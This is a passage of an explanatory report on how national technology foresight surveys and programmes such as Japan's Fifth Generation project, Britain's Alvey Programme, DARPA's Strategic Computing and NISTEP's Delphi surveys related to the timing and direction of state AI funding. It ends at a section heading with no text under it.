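# How national technology foresight programmes steered the pace and direction of AI

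## What is a national technology foresight programme, and how does it reach a budget?

A national technology foresight programme is a systematic, usually state-run effort to judge which technologies will matter over the next 10 to 30 years, in order to guide policy. Most programmes rely on large surveys of experts. Japan published its first survey in 1971 and has run a new one about every five years since. Germany, South Korea, Britain and France followed in the 1990s, and China developed its own programme over roughly the same years. The surveys cover all of science and technology, from earthquake forecasting to artificial wombs, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one of dozens of subjects.

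Governments run foresight programmes partly to help decide where research money goes. But the survey, the national strategy and the spending are separate. Different people decide on each, and a government can have any one of them without the other two. So when a high ranking for AI is followed a few years later by a large AI budget, that is often not proof that the ranking produced the budget.

### Foresight and its neighbours

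The usual definition of foresight comes from the innovation researcher Ben Martin, who described it in 1995 as the systematic study of where science, the economy and society may be heading in the long run, in order to choose the fields of research and new general-purpose technologies that promise the most economic and social benefit. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016), a history of the Japanese programme, repeats this definition.

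Forecasting is narrower than foresight because it takes one subject and extends its past into its future. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from Britain's Government Office for Science, points out that forecasting models assume a fixed picture of how a system works, so they become less reliable the further ahead they run. Foresight practitioners prefer to consider several futures and ask what to do about them. In practice the two overlap. A survey may be called foresight, but asking an expert to name the year something will happen is forecasting. Japanese has long used one word, *yosoku*, for both activities, and the official English name of the Japanese surveys changed to "foresight" only with the eighth survey.

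A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets aims for AI alone, usually with policy measures and sometimes with funding amounts. China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI Plan), which the State Council issued in July 2017, is the best-known example. Ministers can write such a document without basing it on a survey. Industrial policy is broader still, and uses subsidies, tax breaks, state purchasing and trade protection to build up chosen industries.

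Another related field is technology assessment, the study of a technology's social effects and harms. Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024), in *Foresight*, trace foresight back to it. They say German researchers took up Japanese-style foresight around 1990 because they wanted a positive view of the future to complement technology assessment, which often dealt with negative effects. A programme that divides the work this way can easily leave the study of harms to another office.

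### How a Delphi survey works

The standard tool is the Delphi survey, in which the same experts answer a questionnaire at least twice and see the group's earlier answers before each new round. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close military ties, developed it in the early 1950s as a substitute for committees. According to *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968), committees go wrong because one persuasive person dominates, members want the group's approval, and nobody likes to retract an opinion given in public. Delphi participants answer separately and anonymously. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. Their largest estimate was about 100 times their smallest at the start and about three times after five questionnaires.

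The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute under Japan's education and science ministry, used this procedure at national scale in the country's tenth survey, in 2014. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) later checked how the repetition had affected the answers.

Committees in eight fields began by writing 932 topics, each describing a future technology or development for experts to rate. The field covering information technology had 114 topics, and AI was one of its twelve subfields. A typical topic from that field was technology that automatically inspects large-scale software and fixes minor bugs.

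In September 2014 NISTEP opened a web questionnaire, and 4,309 people answered. They rated each topic's importance on a four-point scale, along with its uncertainty, its ethical sensitivity and Japan's competitiveness in it. They also said whether they expected it to happen. If they did, they gave two years between 2015 and 2050, one for technical success anywhere in the world and another for practical use in Japanese society. Finally, they chose the policy measure that mattered most from people, resources, collaboration, and the surrounding rules and conditions. Resources were the most common choice for getting the technology to work on 566 of the 932 topics.

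In October the same people saw the collected results and could revise. Only 1,933 of them came back.

In an invented example, nine experts consider the topic "software that checks a commercial contract as reliably as a trained lawyer".

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round year | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 |
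| Second-round year | 2024 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 | 2038 | 2050 |
| Importance (1 to 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The forecast date is the median, the middle of the nine answers when sorted by date, which is 2032 in the first round. The spread is the interquartile range, the gap between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way along. These are the third and seventh answers, 2028 and 2040, so the spread is 12 years. After feedback, the median moves to 2034 and the spread shrinks to 5 years (2031 to 2036). Experts A and I did not change their answers, but neither answer appears in the summary, so people who read only the published figures won't know that anyone gave A's answer, even if it turns out to be right.

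The importance score is the average rating. Nine experts gave a total of 29 points, so the score is 3.2 on a scale of 1 to 4, or 74 when rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Other surveys use a scale of 0 to 2, so a score can't be interpreted without its scale.

Real experts change their answers less than these invented ones. In the 2014 survey, more than four fifths of individual date answers stayed the same between rounds. Yokoo and Koshiba still found that, among people who answered both rounds, the spread of dates narrowed on 40 to 50 per cent of topics. Dates that changed usually moved later, by two or three years. Importance ratings, which most resemble a funding priority, barely changed, with 96 per cent the same in both rounds. The Delphi procedure therefore had almost no effect on these ratings. They are roughly the result of a single opinion poll in which about 60 per cent of respondents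 rated their own expertise on the topic as low.

Surveys that average experts' answers are known to hide minority views. A few months before high-temperature superconductors were discovered in 1986, some respondents to a Japanese survey wrote comments pointing to early success, but the averaging hid them. For that reason, NISTEP based its main analysis in 2014 on the first-round answers, which the experts gave before seeing one another's.

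Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. In 1964 RAND gave its own staff almanac-style questions with known answers. The group that received feedback converged more tightly than a control group that received none, but its estimates were no more accurate. Brown also reports a trial in which graduate students using Delphi forecast 16 economic series better than classmates using ordinary methods. They forecast only the coming quarter, however, so the result is weak evidence about 20-year forecasts. In *Delphi Assessment*, published by RAND, Sackman (1974) called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Cuhls and colleagues answer that such criticism applies more to how people used the surveys than to the method itself. This dispute matters less for judging the surveys' influence, because a ministry can act on a forecast date even if it is wrong.

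### The rest of the toolkit

Few programmes still rely on Delphi alone. Horizon scanning is a systematic search of journals, patents and news for early signs of change, increasingly done with machine-learning tools. Scenarios describe several different futures in detail so that officials can test a policy against them. A roadmap sets out the stages that lead to a chosen goal. A critical-technology list, such as France's *100 Key Technologies* of 1995, an early one, gives no dates and only names the technologies a country considers essential. An official list that brings preferential funding, tax treatment or protection is a strategic technology list, and it affects budgets much more directly than any survey does.

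### How the practice spread

RAND first applied Delphi to the long-range future in 1964, when six expert panels looked 25 to 50 years ahead. One panel dealt with automation. The results Brown highlighted included the possibility that automation would cause serious social upheaval and that people would almost completely accept the need for regulation.

Japan imported the method a few years later. According to Cuhls, the government thought it lacked a strategic vision for science and technology while the country was catching up with the industrialised world. It wanted a shared picture of the future that could guide industry, which did most of the research. Most other countries lost interest in technological forecasting after the oil shock of 1973 because forecasters had not predicted it, but Japan drew the opposite conclusion and continued forecasting.

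European interest revived after 1984, when the British researchers John Irvine and Ben Martin published a comparison of foresight in several countries. Okamura (2024), a NISTEP researcher's talk on imagining desirable futures (*個々人の多様な価値観に基づく「ありたい」未来像の共創*), lists the first national exercises that followed as Germany in 1992 and 1993, South Korea in 1993, and Britain and France in 1994. According to Physics World's *Living with foresight*, exercises in that decade normally divided the economy into 15 or so sectors, with a panel of experts for each. Germany's 1993 Delphi survey repeated Japan's fifth survey a year later, and the two countries still shared about 30 per cent of the topics for the sixth. Agreement between national surveys about what is important may therefore partly reflect shared questions.

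China's starting date depends on what one counts. Yuan's presentation *History of S&T Foresight in China*, from an institute under the science ministry, lists a first round in the 1980s and a second, covering 61 technologies, in 1992–95. Okamura's table gives 1999. Surveys on the Japanese scale took place from the turn of the century. *Technology foresight and critical technology selection in China* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2004) describes one in which the organisers invited more than 1,300 experts to judge 222 topics. The round of 2003–05 fed into the national medium- and long-term plan for science. The early 2000s is a fair date for when foresight had a firm place in Chinese planning, though the first attempt came earlier.

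### From survey to project

A foresight body has very little money to give away. In fiscal 2024 NISTEP had 43 posts and a budget of about 950 million yen for all its work, of which the surveys are only a part. A foresight body's survey results reach a laboratory only through other people's decisions, first on a plan, then on a priority list, then on budget lines, and finally on projects.

According to Cuhls, Japan's early surveys had no explicit role in public policy and only indirect effects on research funding. That changed after a 1995 law created the Basic Plan, a five-year government plan for science and technology of the kind South Korea also has. In 2001 a council chaired by the prime minister took over drafting the plan, and NISTEP brought its eighth survey forward so the results would be ready for the plan starting in 2006.

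A recent British case shows the first part of the chain from foresight to budget. For the Government Office for Science's *Drivers of technological needs project* (2024), 60 experts scored technical capabilities from 1 to 5 by how much they mattered to four national goals, then held workshops to debate the ones they had disagreed about most. They ended with 68 capabilities. Officials used the work in comparing 50 technologies, and the government's Science and Technology Framework cited it as underpinning the choice of critical technologies. This is good evidence that the survey fed into the government's list, but it does not yet show that any spending changed as a result.

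The process that links foresight to a budget can fail at any stage, even when experts are writing and rating topics. Those experts also want funding for their own fields, as Cuhls acknowledges, so a high score may reflect the size of a research community that already has money. Planners may then not read the results. An evaluation in 2014–15 found that Japanese policymakers hardly knew the foresight programme existed. Yet Innovation 25, a government strategy, had based its stories of the future on Delphi results, and readers forgot where the material came from. The presence or absence of a citation is therefore not proof of whether foresight influenced a policy.

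The next stage removes detail. Japan's second Basic Plan, approved in 2001, named four priority areas: life sciences, information and communications, the environment, and nanotechnology and materials. Money under a heading as broad as "information and communications" can go to machine learning or to optical cable, and the ranking of a single AI topic does not affect which. Once a list exists, a ministry can move old projects under the new heading and report an increase. The officials who write the call for proposals and the reviewers who score the proposals still decide what counts as a "project in AI".

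Foresight programmes can also influence companies outside the budget process, in ways no budget line would show. Cuhls recounts that in 1972 Japanese ministries used the Delphi results to send companies a clear signal to invest in the fax machine.

### Three tests of steering

One test of a foresight exercise is whether its experts ranked AI highly before outside events, such as a technical breakthrough, a rival's programme or a commercial boom, would have brought AI to a minister's attention without a survey. An expert panel that put AI near the top in 2014 showed more foresight than one that did so in 2017, the year after the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The test uses the date when the experts answered, which can be a year or more before publication. It also uses AI's rank against other topics rather than its mere inclusion, because a list of 932 topics will always contain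 some AI.

Money counts as having moved after a foresight programme only if a budget line grew faster than research spending in general once the results had reached the people who set that budget. Announced totals, hoped-for private investment and relabelled projects do not count.

No one can be certain whether the budget would have moved without the survey. The Government Office for Science tells its own practitioners that proving after the event that an effect came from futures work "will be hard". Researchers can still compare a country that held a survey with governments that funded AI at the same time without one, and compare the topics it funded with those that scored just as well and got nothing. The first comparison is a severe test of a survey's influence. Cuhls observes that governments copy one another's technology policies and end up backing the same fields, such as nanotechnology.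 If nearly every rich country paid for AI within a few years of the others, a survey can hardly explain why any one of them did. But even if a country would have funded AI anyway, a survey might have affected the pace by making it start earlier, or the direction by leading it to pay for robots rather than language software.

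## Did Japan's Fifth Generation project start a state-led AI race in the 1980s?

Between 1982 and 1984, Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community each began a large programme of advanced computer research that included AI. Japan moved first, and Britain's programme was largely a reaction to Japan's. US officials, however, wanted funding before they had heard of the Japanese plan, and then used the plan to get it. This differs from the usual account, in which the others all reacted to Japan. Donahue, for example, writes in *The Next Generation Computer* that the United States "followed suit".

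### A ministry chooses a kind of computer

In 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up a committee to work out what kind of computer should come next. JIPDEC (1993), a Japanese body that promotes computing, dates this preliminary study to 1979–81. The committee's work resembled foresight, but it was separate from the five-yearly Delphi surveys, which another agency ran. It was also much more closely tied to funding, because MITI could pay for the project.

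In a draft book review, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1983) credited the idea to Kazuhiro Fuchi of the Electrotechnical Laboratory. Fuchi thought that computers in the 1990s should process knowledge as well as data. The committee chose two technologies for this.

The committee chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, if the computer is told that Aiko is Ben's mother, that Ben is Chie's father, and that a grandmother is the mother of a parent, it can find Chie's grandmother without step-by-step instructions. With thousands of rules, the number of possible chains of reasoning grows very quickly, so the committee also chose parallel computers, in which many processors work on different parts of a problem at once.

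MITI presented the plan to foreign researchers at a conference in October 1981 and launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. The name implied a successor to four generations of computers, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. The newly created Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) ran the project with staff on loan from Japanese computer manufacturers. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the workforce at around 100 young engineers.

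ICOT's engineers first built machines that followed one line of inference at a time, then parallel ones, and developed programming languages for them. These were close to the prototype described in ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, which would combine logical inference from a knowledge base with parallel processing. But the machines failed commercially, and from April 1993 JIPDEC spent two years trying to spread the technology.

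Many foreigners had expected much more. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the 1981 announcement as a plan for machines capable of human intelligence. McCarthy, who read it more carefully at the time, called "knowledge information processing" a vague term that promised important advances towards AI without committing anyone to a specific level of performance. Foreign governments could easily see such a vague aim as a threat.

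### Britain changes its mind

Britain had turned away from AI less than ten years earlier. In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill submitted a report on AI to the Science Research Council, which funded British university research, and the council published it in 1973. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described the report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He saw real gains in factory automation and in using computers to study psychology and the nervous system. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he was far more dismissive of research into AI for its own sake.

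Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given Lighthill a steer before he began his supposedly independent report. Many people have since blamed him for the sharp slowdown in British AI research that followed, but if the council already leaned towards cuts, he may have ratified its choice more than he caused it. An expert exercise can ratify a decision to make cuts as easily as a decision to start a new programme.

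The reversal came soon after the Japanese conference, which a British government mission attended. Ministers asked John Alvey, a British Telecom executive, to lead a committee on advanced information technology. Alvey (1983) states in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* that the government formed the committee in response to the Japanese programme and received the committee's report in October 1982. The resulting Alvey Programme began in 1983. Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) gives the programme's budget as £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry. The money funded AI, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", along with chip design, software engineering and research on how people use computers.

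There is a strong case that Japan caused this programme. The timing fits, and Alvey himself named Japan as the reason. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, asks why ministers who preached withdrawal from the market, favoured competition and opposed picking winners paid rival firms to do research together. Ministers with those beliefs seem unlikely to have found £200 million for this in 1983 without a foreign threat.

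Britain and Japan were rivals, but they were also in contact. Japan had invited Britain to take part in the Fifth Generation project, and Hansard (1985), the record of Parliament, mentions a visit by an ICOT delegation in October 1985 in return for a British visit.

### An American plan that needed a reason

The American programme had earlier roots. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had been the main patron of American AI since the 1960s, but in the mid-1970s its director, George Heilmeier, demanded practical results and cut basic research. Robert Kahn took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow, and by 1982 it had $82 million a year. Kahn already thought, before MITI announced anything, that chips, parallel computers and AI were all close to major advances and that American universities had more talent than money.

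Kahn took his idea for a much larger programme to a new DARPA director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as the Japanese plan became public. Cooper came to think Japan mainly wanted machine translation, had chosen the wrong technical path and posed no major threat. But, as Roland recounts, he also saw that the Fifth Generation would be a strong argument for getting money from Congress.

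Successive drafts of the American plan show how he and Kahn used it. In September 1982 Kahn proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million over six years, and cited competition with Japan to justify the amount. By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival, but the plan still centred on chips, parallel computers and AI. The final version, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with critical problems in defence and the chance to exploit recent technical advances. Because the rival changed while the technologies stayed the same, officials had probably chosen the technologies first.

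Japan came up again in the debate in Congress. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. American researchers had invented expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take the lead in AI, as it had in other American technologies. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a magazine extract from the book, opens with Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*.

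Feigenbaum also testified to a House committee and recommended DARPA, which had long funded his work, as one of the bodies that could respond to the challenge. Many computer scientists thought he was exaggerating. In the later version of his review, McCarthy objected to "apocalyptic language" suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive. But he also noted that Western computer scientists were using the Japanese project to spur on their governments.

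Congress was more alarmed than DARPA. Cooper requested $50 million for the first year, and a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told him to spend substantially more. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told Roland and Shiman, and said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument. President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983. DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing in ten years, on top of its existing computing budget.

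Citing the Japanese project could help DARPA win funding even if the people who cited it didn't believe the argument. Roland attributes the programme to Kahn's technical vision, Reagan's military build-up, the Japanese project, and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. He declines to guess what would have happened without any one of them. DARPA's budget would probably have grown anyway, since Reagan's officials planned to double defence spending. The Japanese project probably made the programme larger and easier to get through Congress, but there is much less evidence that it determined what DARPA wanted to build.

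### Companies and the European Community

American companies organised their own response. In early 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida, partly because academics had warned about Japan. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint research company that opened in September 1983 with 19 member firms. Over eight years its members invested about $300 million in software, computer architecture, chip packaging and computer-aided design.

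MCC was not state-led, and many of its founders were wary of government money because of the red tape. The government did help in 1984, when Congress reduced the antitrust damages that companies risked by doing research together. More than 173 research consortia had registered by 1991.

The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, began its first full phase in 1984 with a five-year budget of 1.5 billion ECU (the European currency unit). The Community and the participants each paid half. The programme covered microelectronics, software, and office and factory systems as well as knowledge processing. The Fifth Generation project seems to have strengthened the case for ESPRIT rather than prompted it, since the European Commission had already called for a common response to American and Japanese strength in information technology in 1979, two years before MITI's conference.

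Some American officials welcomed the stimulus from Japan's project. An undated American paper from the 1980s, which the Nautilus Institute (2012) published, says the Japanese "may have done a great service" by focusing world attention on advanced computers. It lists research in Britain, France, West Germany and the United States, and calls American technical dominance a matter of national security.

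### Was it a race?

This report uses "AI race" to mean that states or firms speed up because they believe rivals are doing so. The British government and the US Congress fit that description, but Cooper and Kahn, who planned the American programme, mostly do not, because they had visited Japan and thought it was far behind.

The historian Colin Garvey holds American experts responsible for the race because they portrayed the project as an economic threat. In *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (Garvey, 2019), he argues that policymakers across the developed world believed them and funded AI projects of their own. The project had no plans for commercial products, and Garvey presents it as the first large national AI programme free of military influence and corporate profit motives, open to foreigners and directed at public goods.

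Roland's evidence supports much of this, especially the part about Congress, but Garvey makes the Japanese side look a little too innocent. A trade ministry paid for the project and computer manufacturers staffed it, so foreign governments had some reason to expect commercial consequences, even if none were planned. Japan had also recently overtaken the United States in memory chips.

In *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020), Garvey argues that the 1981 announcement set off a global race lasting more than a decade. His two papers are consistent if the announcement set off the race because of how other people interpreted it.

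The spending figures also give no support to the fear that Japan would outspend everyone else. Kahn warned in his 1982 proposal that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology, but Strategic Computing alone ended up costing more than twice as much as the Fifth Generation project. The comparison is rough because the American total included chips and military applications.

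### Objections to automated warfare

To win over Congress and the armed forces, Cooper insisted that Strategic Computing promise specific military products. The October 1983 plan promised three. An autonomous land vehicle would scout enemy territory, a "pilot's associate" would advise fighter pilots, and a battle management system would help naval commanders choose a plan of attack.

These promises drew opposition from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that grew out of an electronic discussion about nuclear war at the research centre Xerox PARC in October 1981. Its members called the planned machines "killer robots". They expected the scout vehicle to become a robot tank, and asked who would write its rules for opening fire and how it would recognise friendly troops or children. They also argued that AI was unreliable. Severo Ornstein, who had helped build the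 forerunner of the internet, said the field had been "full of false promises and hype".

They feared automated nuclear war most. Two weeks after CPSR incorporated in March 1983, Reagan announced the missile defence programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. CPSR argued that nobody could write error-free software for such a complex system and that a mistake could start a war. In a Senate hearing, Paul Tsongas and Joe Biden pressed Cooper on whether a president would have time to decide before an automated system fired at Soviet missiles. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical, and Biden said he did not want the programme in the hands of a man like Cooper.

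CPSR suspected that Strategic Computing was a cover for missile defence. Roland found no evidence of the hidden relationship it feared, and Cooper himself doubted that missile defence would work. The two programmes became linked later, when the missile defence office helped pay for Strategic Computing's parallel computers after budget cuts. CPSR's concern about unreliable software and the loss of human control did not depend on this suspicion. It had little effect on the funding, and Roland reports that CPSR's opposition improved the programme's reputation in the Pentagon.

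The programme was already under way by December 1984, when two members of a Defense Science Board panel questioned in the panel's report whether AI was ready for the planned uses. They were Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, who had helped to build the SAGE air defence system. Brooks warned of "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ripe.

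### What the money bought

Brooks had good reason to worry. DARPA's planners estimated that the land vehicle would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules a second. Systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle passed obstacle-avoidance tests in 1987 but never became the scout DARPA had planned.

The navy got more practical use from its share. By 1987 an expert system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters could do in 90 minutes certain planning tasks that took the staff 15 hours. The navy found another system, on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, useful enough to send on a six-month deployment, even though it could not work in real time.

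American funding began to shrink in 1986, mainly because of wider budget cuts rather than disappointment with AI. Congress had cut defence research, and a deficit-reduction law of December 1985 forced further cuts across the government. Reagan exempted missile defence, so other military programmes had to absorb more of the cuts. The Strategic Computing budget for the year at DARPA's main computing office fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. The office's computer architecture programme lost more than a third of its funding, while funding for its AI programme fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and recovered the next year.

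Doubts about the technology came on top of the budget cuts. Jack Schwartz, who took over the office in late 1987, saw little promise in expert systems and would not fund them further. Strategic Computing gradually turned into a programme for high-performance computing and ended in 1993 without producing the machine intelligence its founders had promised. Commentators often call such slumps AI "winters". Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, cautions that AI insiders have written most histories of the field, usually from an American point of view.

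Britain's results were also mixed. In *Look Back in Alvey*, Brian Oakley, who directed the Alvey Programme from 1983 to 1987, credits it with creating a pool of skilled technologists and improving cooperation between universities and industry. But he concludes that research funding alone was not enough to build a high-technology industry.

The episode probably brought money to AI laboratories sooner than they would otherwise have received it, most clearly in Britain. It also directed much of that money towards hand-written rules and specialised computers. DARPA bought researchers computers designed for LISP, then the main programming language of AI, just as the field was moving to cheaper general-purpose workstations. Parallel computing proved a much better investment, since today's AI depends on it. Today's AI also depends on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following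 hand-written rules, but neither the Japanese nor the American plan centred on them.

Both programmes also took shape while the personal computer was creating a mass market. Most professional computer scientists, including DARPA's, looked down on these machines. Roland judges that competition in that market eventually paid for far more research and development than the billion dollars DARPA spent on Strategic Computing.

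## What did Japan's five-yearly surveys say about AI, and did funding follow?

Japan's Delphi surveys included AI topics while the Fifth Generation project was running, then dropped almost all of them as interest in AI faded. AI topics returned in large numbers only in 2019. By then the government had opened three AI research centres and started most of its AI programmes, which means that much of the funding came before the expert ratings that might have justified it.

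### AI topics from 1987 to 2025

NISTEP keeps every survey topic since 1971, about 10,000, in a searchable database. Two NISTEP researchers, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), searched it for "AI" and *jinkō chinō* (artificial intelligence) for a paper on how forecasts about AI have changed (*生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*). They found 122 matches, all from the fourth survey or later. The table shows their counts alongside the total number of topics. For surveys up to 2015, the totals come from Kishimoto, Yokoo, Akaike and colleagues (2016), who compared highly rated topics with later policy.

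| Survey published | All topics | Topics naming AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1,071 | 13 | 1.2% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 14 | 1.2% |
| 1997 | 1,072 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 2001 | 1,065 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2005 | 858 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2010 | 832 | 0 | 0% |
| 2015 | 932 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 2019 | 702 | 29 | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 836 | 44 | 5.3% |

The 2005 survey had one AI topic, a chip that could understand emotions, and experts rated its importance at 49 out of 100. The survey published in March 2010 had no topic that named AI. Two years later a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, set off the present AI boom.

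Kishimoto and Tomizawa match the two peaks in the table to the AI booms of the 1980s and the years since 2010. They note that topics predate publication, because panels must first agree on the wording and experts must answer twice. They think the panels came up with the 1987 topics in the early 1980s, just as that boom was starting. The delay has since become shorter. According to NISTEP, the panels chose the topics for the 2015 survey and the experts rated them between April and October 2014. The survey still had only six AI topics, about two years after deep learning's success.

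In an overview of the twelfth survey (*第12回科学技術予測調査の概要*), NISTEP (2024) concedes that the Delphi method may miss breakthroughs. In 2010 the problem arose before there were any answers to average, because the panels had written no topic that named AI. A respondent who expected a breakthrough in AI therefore had nothing obvious to rate.

A keyword count is a rough measure, though. It misses AI work described in other terms, such as speech recognition or machine translation. Only five information technology topics in the 2014 survey matched the search, even though AI had its own subfield. The search also misses a materials topic, recorded by Cuhls, that proposed using neural networks to estimate a material's structure. On the other hand, it counts topics in which AI is one tool among several, and panels probably write more of those when the term is fashionable. Part of the swing from 0 to 44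 therefore reflects a change in vocabulary, and the real low point was probably not as low as the count shows.

Scores are a better guide to priority than counts. In 1987 three of the 13 AI topics reached the top tenth of the whole survey, including robots for work in space, which scored 90 out of 100. In 2014 no AI topic did. The highest-scoring one, a portable AI the size of a lunch box, scored 83, and the top tenth began at 87. The experts rated data more highly, and two of the four top-scoring topics that year concerned "big data". Information technology as a whole supplied 21 of the 85 topics in the top tenth. This is the best evidence that the surveys anticipated something important about modern AI, which depends on large amounts of data and computing. But while the results supported funding data science and computers in general, they gave no particular reason to fund AI.

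### The 2019 and 2025 surveys

By 2019 the Delphi questionnaire was one part of a larger exercise. NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) describes how about 100 people met in January 2018 and imagined fifty versions of Japanese society in 2040. Panels totalling 74 experts then wrote 702 topics in seven fields, and 5,352 people rated them between February and June 2019. NISTEP used machine learning to sort the topics into 32 clusters, which experts turned into 16 research areas. NISTEP then combined the topics and the imagined societies into a scenario.

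The highest-rated of the 702 topics was technology "such as AI, IoT, and robots" that would greatly raise farm productivity and end labour shortages. (IoT, the internet of things, means everyday devices connected to a network.) It scored 1.57 on a scale from −2 to +2. On its own, this score looks like a strong expert endorsement of AI.

The way NISTEP prepared the topics weakens that endorsement. Before the panels wrote them, its staff collected government strategies and the themes and allocations of top-down government research funds. Slides from the education and science ministry also list minutes of government advisory councils among the material. NISTEP also assumed that Society 5.0, the government's existing vision of a society built on data and AI, would go ahead. If ministries were already paying for AI, it was likely to appear among the topics, and experts would then rate it. Using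 such material is sensible for covering current research, but it means the survey isn't an independent check on what the government was already doing.

Respondents also change their scores in response to the news. Koiwai (2026), a science journalist writing about the twelfth survey (*融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*), gives the example of a lightweight sensor for detecting infections, which scored 1.00 in 2019 and 1.44 in a follow-up survey in 2021, after Covid-19 had arrived. That change was reasonable, and a similar reaction could account for some of the rise in AI's standing after 2012.

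The 2025 survey had 836 topics in eight fields, and "AI" now appeared in the name of the information technology field. NISTEP surveyed experts in two rounds from June 2024, and more than 4,700 took part. Kurogi (2025), also of NISTEP, writes in a paper on the survey's design (*第12回科学技術予測調査*) that NISTEP first collected more than 2,300 suggestions of promising technologies from its network of experts. Many concerned AI, including some from people who work in other fields. The final AI topics were also spread across fields. Only 16 of the 44 were under information technology, and most of the others were in fields such as medicine, farming and construction.

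Yet AI was absent from the top five, which Koiwai lists with scores on a scale of 0 to 2:

| Topic | Score |
|---|---|
| Reusing more resources in battery manufacture | 1.95 |
| Managing urban floods caused by torrential rain | 1.89 |
| Warning before a river bank breaks | 1.87 |
| Preventing intrusion into control systems for infrastructure, cars and personal devices | 1.85 |
| Detailed weather and disaster-risk prediction | 1.81 |

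These topics name problems to solve, and AI could be one means among others of solving several of them. Among topics that did name AI, the highest score was 86 out of 100. Topics with that score included AI that drafts and compares designs for infrastructure, and the use of AI to create jobs and halve working hours.

### The money came between surveys

Government interest in AI rose sharply between the tenth and eleventh surveys. In an earlier paper on white papers and budgets (*生成AIや人工知能に関連する科学技術白書や科学技術関係予算の推移*), Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2024) counted *jinkō chinō* (artificial intelligence) 19 times in the government's 2015 science white paper and 200 times in the 2016 edition. They also listed 19 research programmes up to fiscal 2021 with AI in their names. All of them began in 2015 or later, and 13 had started by 2018, before anyone answered the 2019 survey.

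One of the earliest programmes, on core technologies for AI and robots, averaged 3.4 billion yen a year from 2015 to 2019. Japanese ministries normally request money in August for the fiscal year that begins the following April, so they would have requested money for a programme starting in 2015 in August 2014, a month before NISTEP opened its questionnaire for the tenth survey.

The research centres also opened early. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology opened an AI centre in May 2015. RIKEN, a large state research institute, followed in April 2016, and the state communications research institute in April 2017. The education and science ministry's 2024 white paper recounts this history and attributes the renewed interest in AI to advances in deep learning and other technology. It doesn't mention the foresight surveys, although NISTEP belongs to the same ministry.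 The project that includes RIKEN's centre was still a substantial item in the Cabinet Office's list of AI spending for fiscal 2025, at 10.55 billion yen.

These were modest sums by international standards. Kishimoto and Tomizawa found 17 programmes for AI and robots in fiscal 2021, worth a total of 20.4 billion yen. They cite figures that put American private investment in generative AI alone at about 220 billion yen that year.

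Their list also shows that funding could continue when AI disappeared from the surveys. Between 2008 and 2011, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, a state funding agency, spent an average of 1.16 billion yen a year on making robots more intelligent, although no topic in the 2010 survey named AI.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the government again acted between surveys. The industry ministry set up a scheme called GENIAC to help Japanese developers pay for computing power. According to the white paper, the scheme was a response to growing international competition over large language models. In February 2024, before experts had received the twelfth survey's questionnaires, the ministry's funding agency chose seven organisations to support.

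### Plans, a law and a much larger budget

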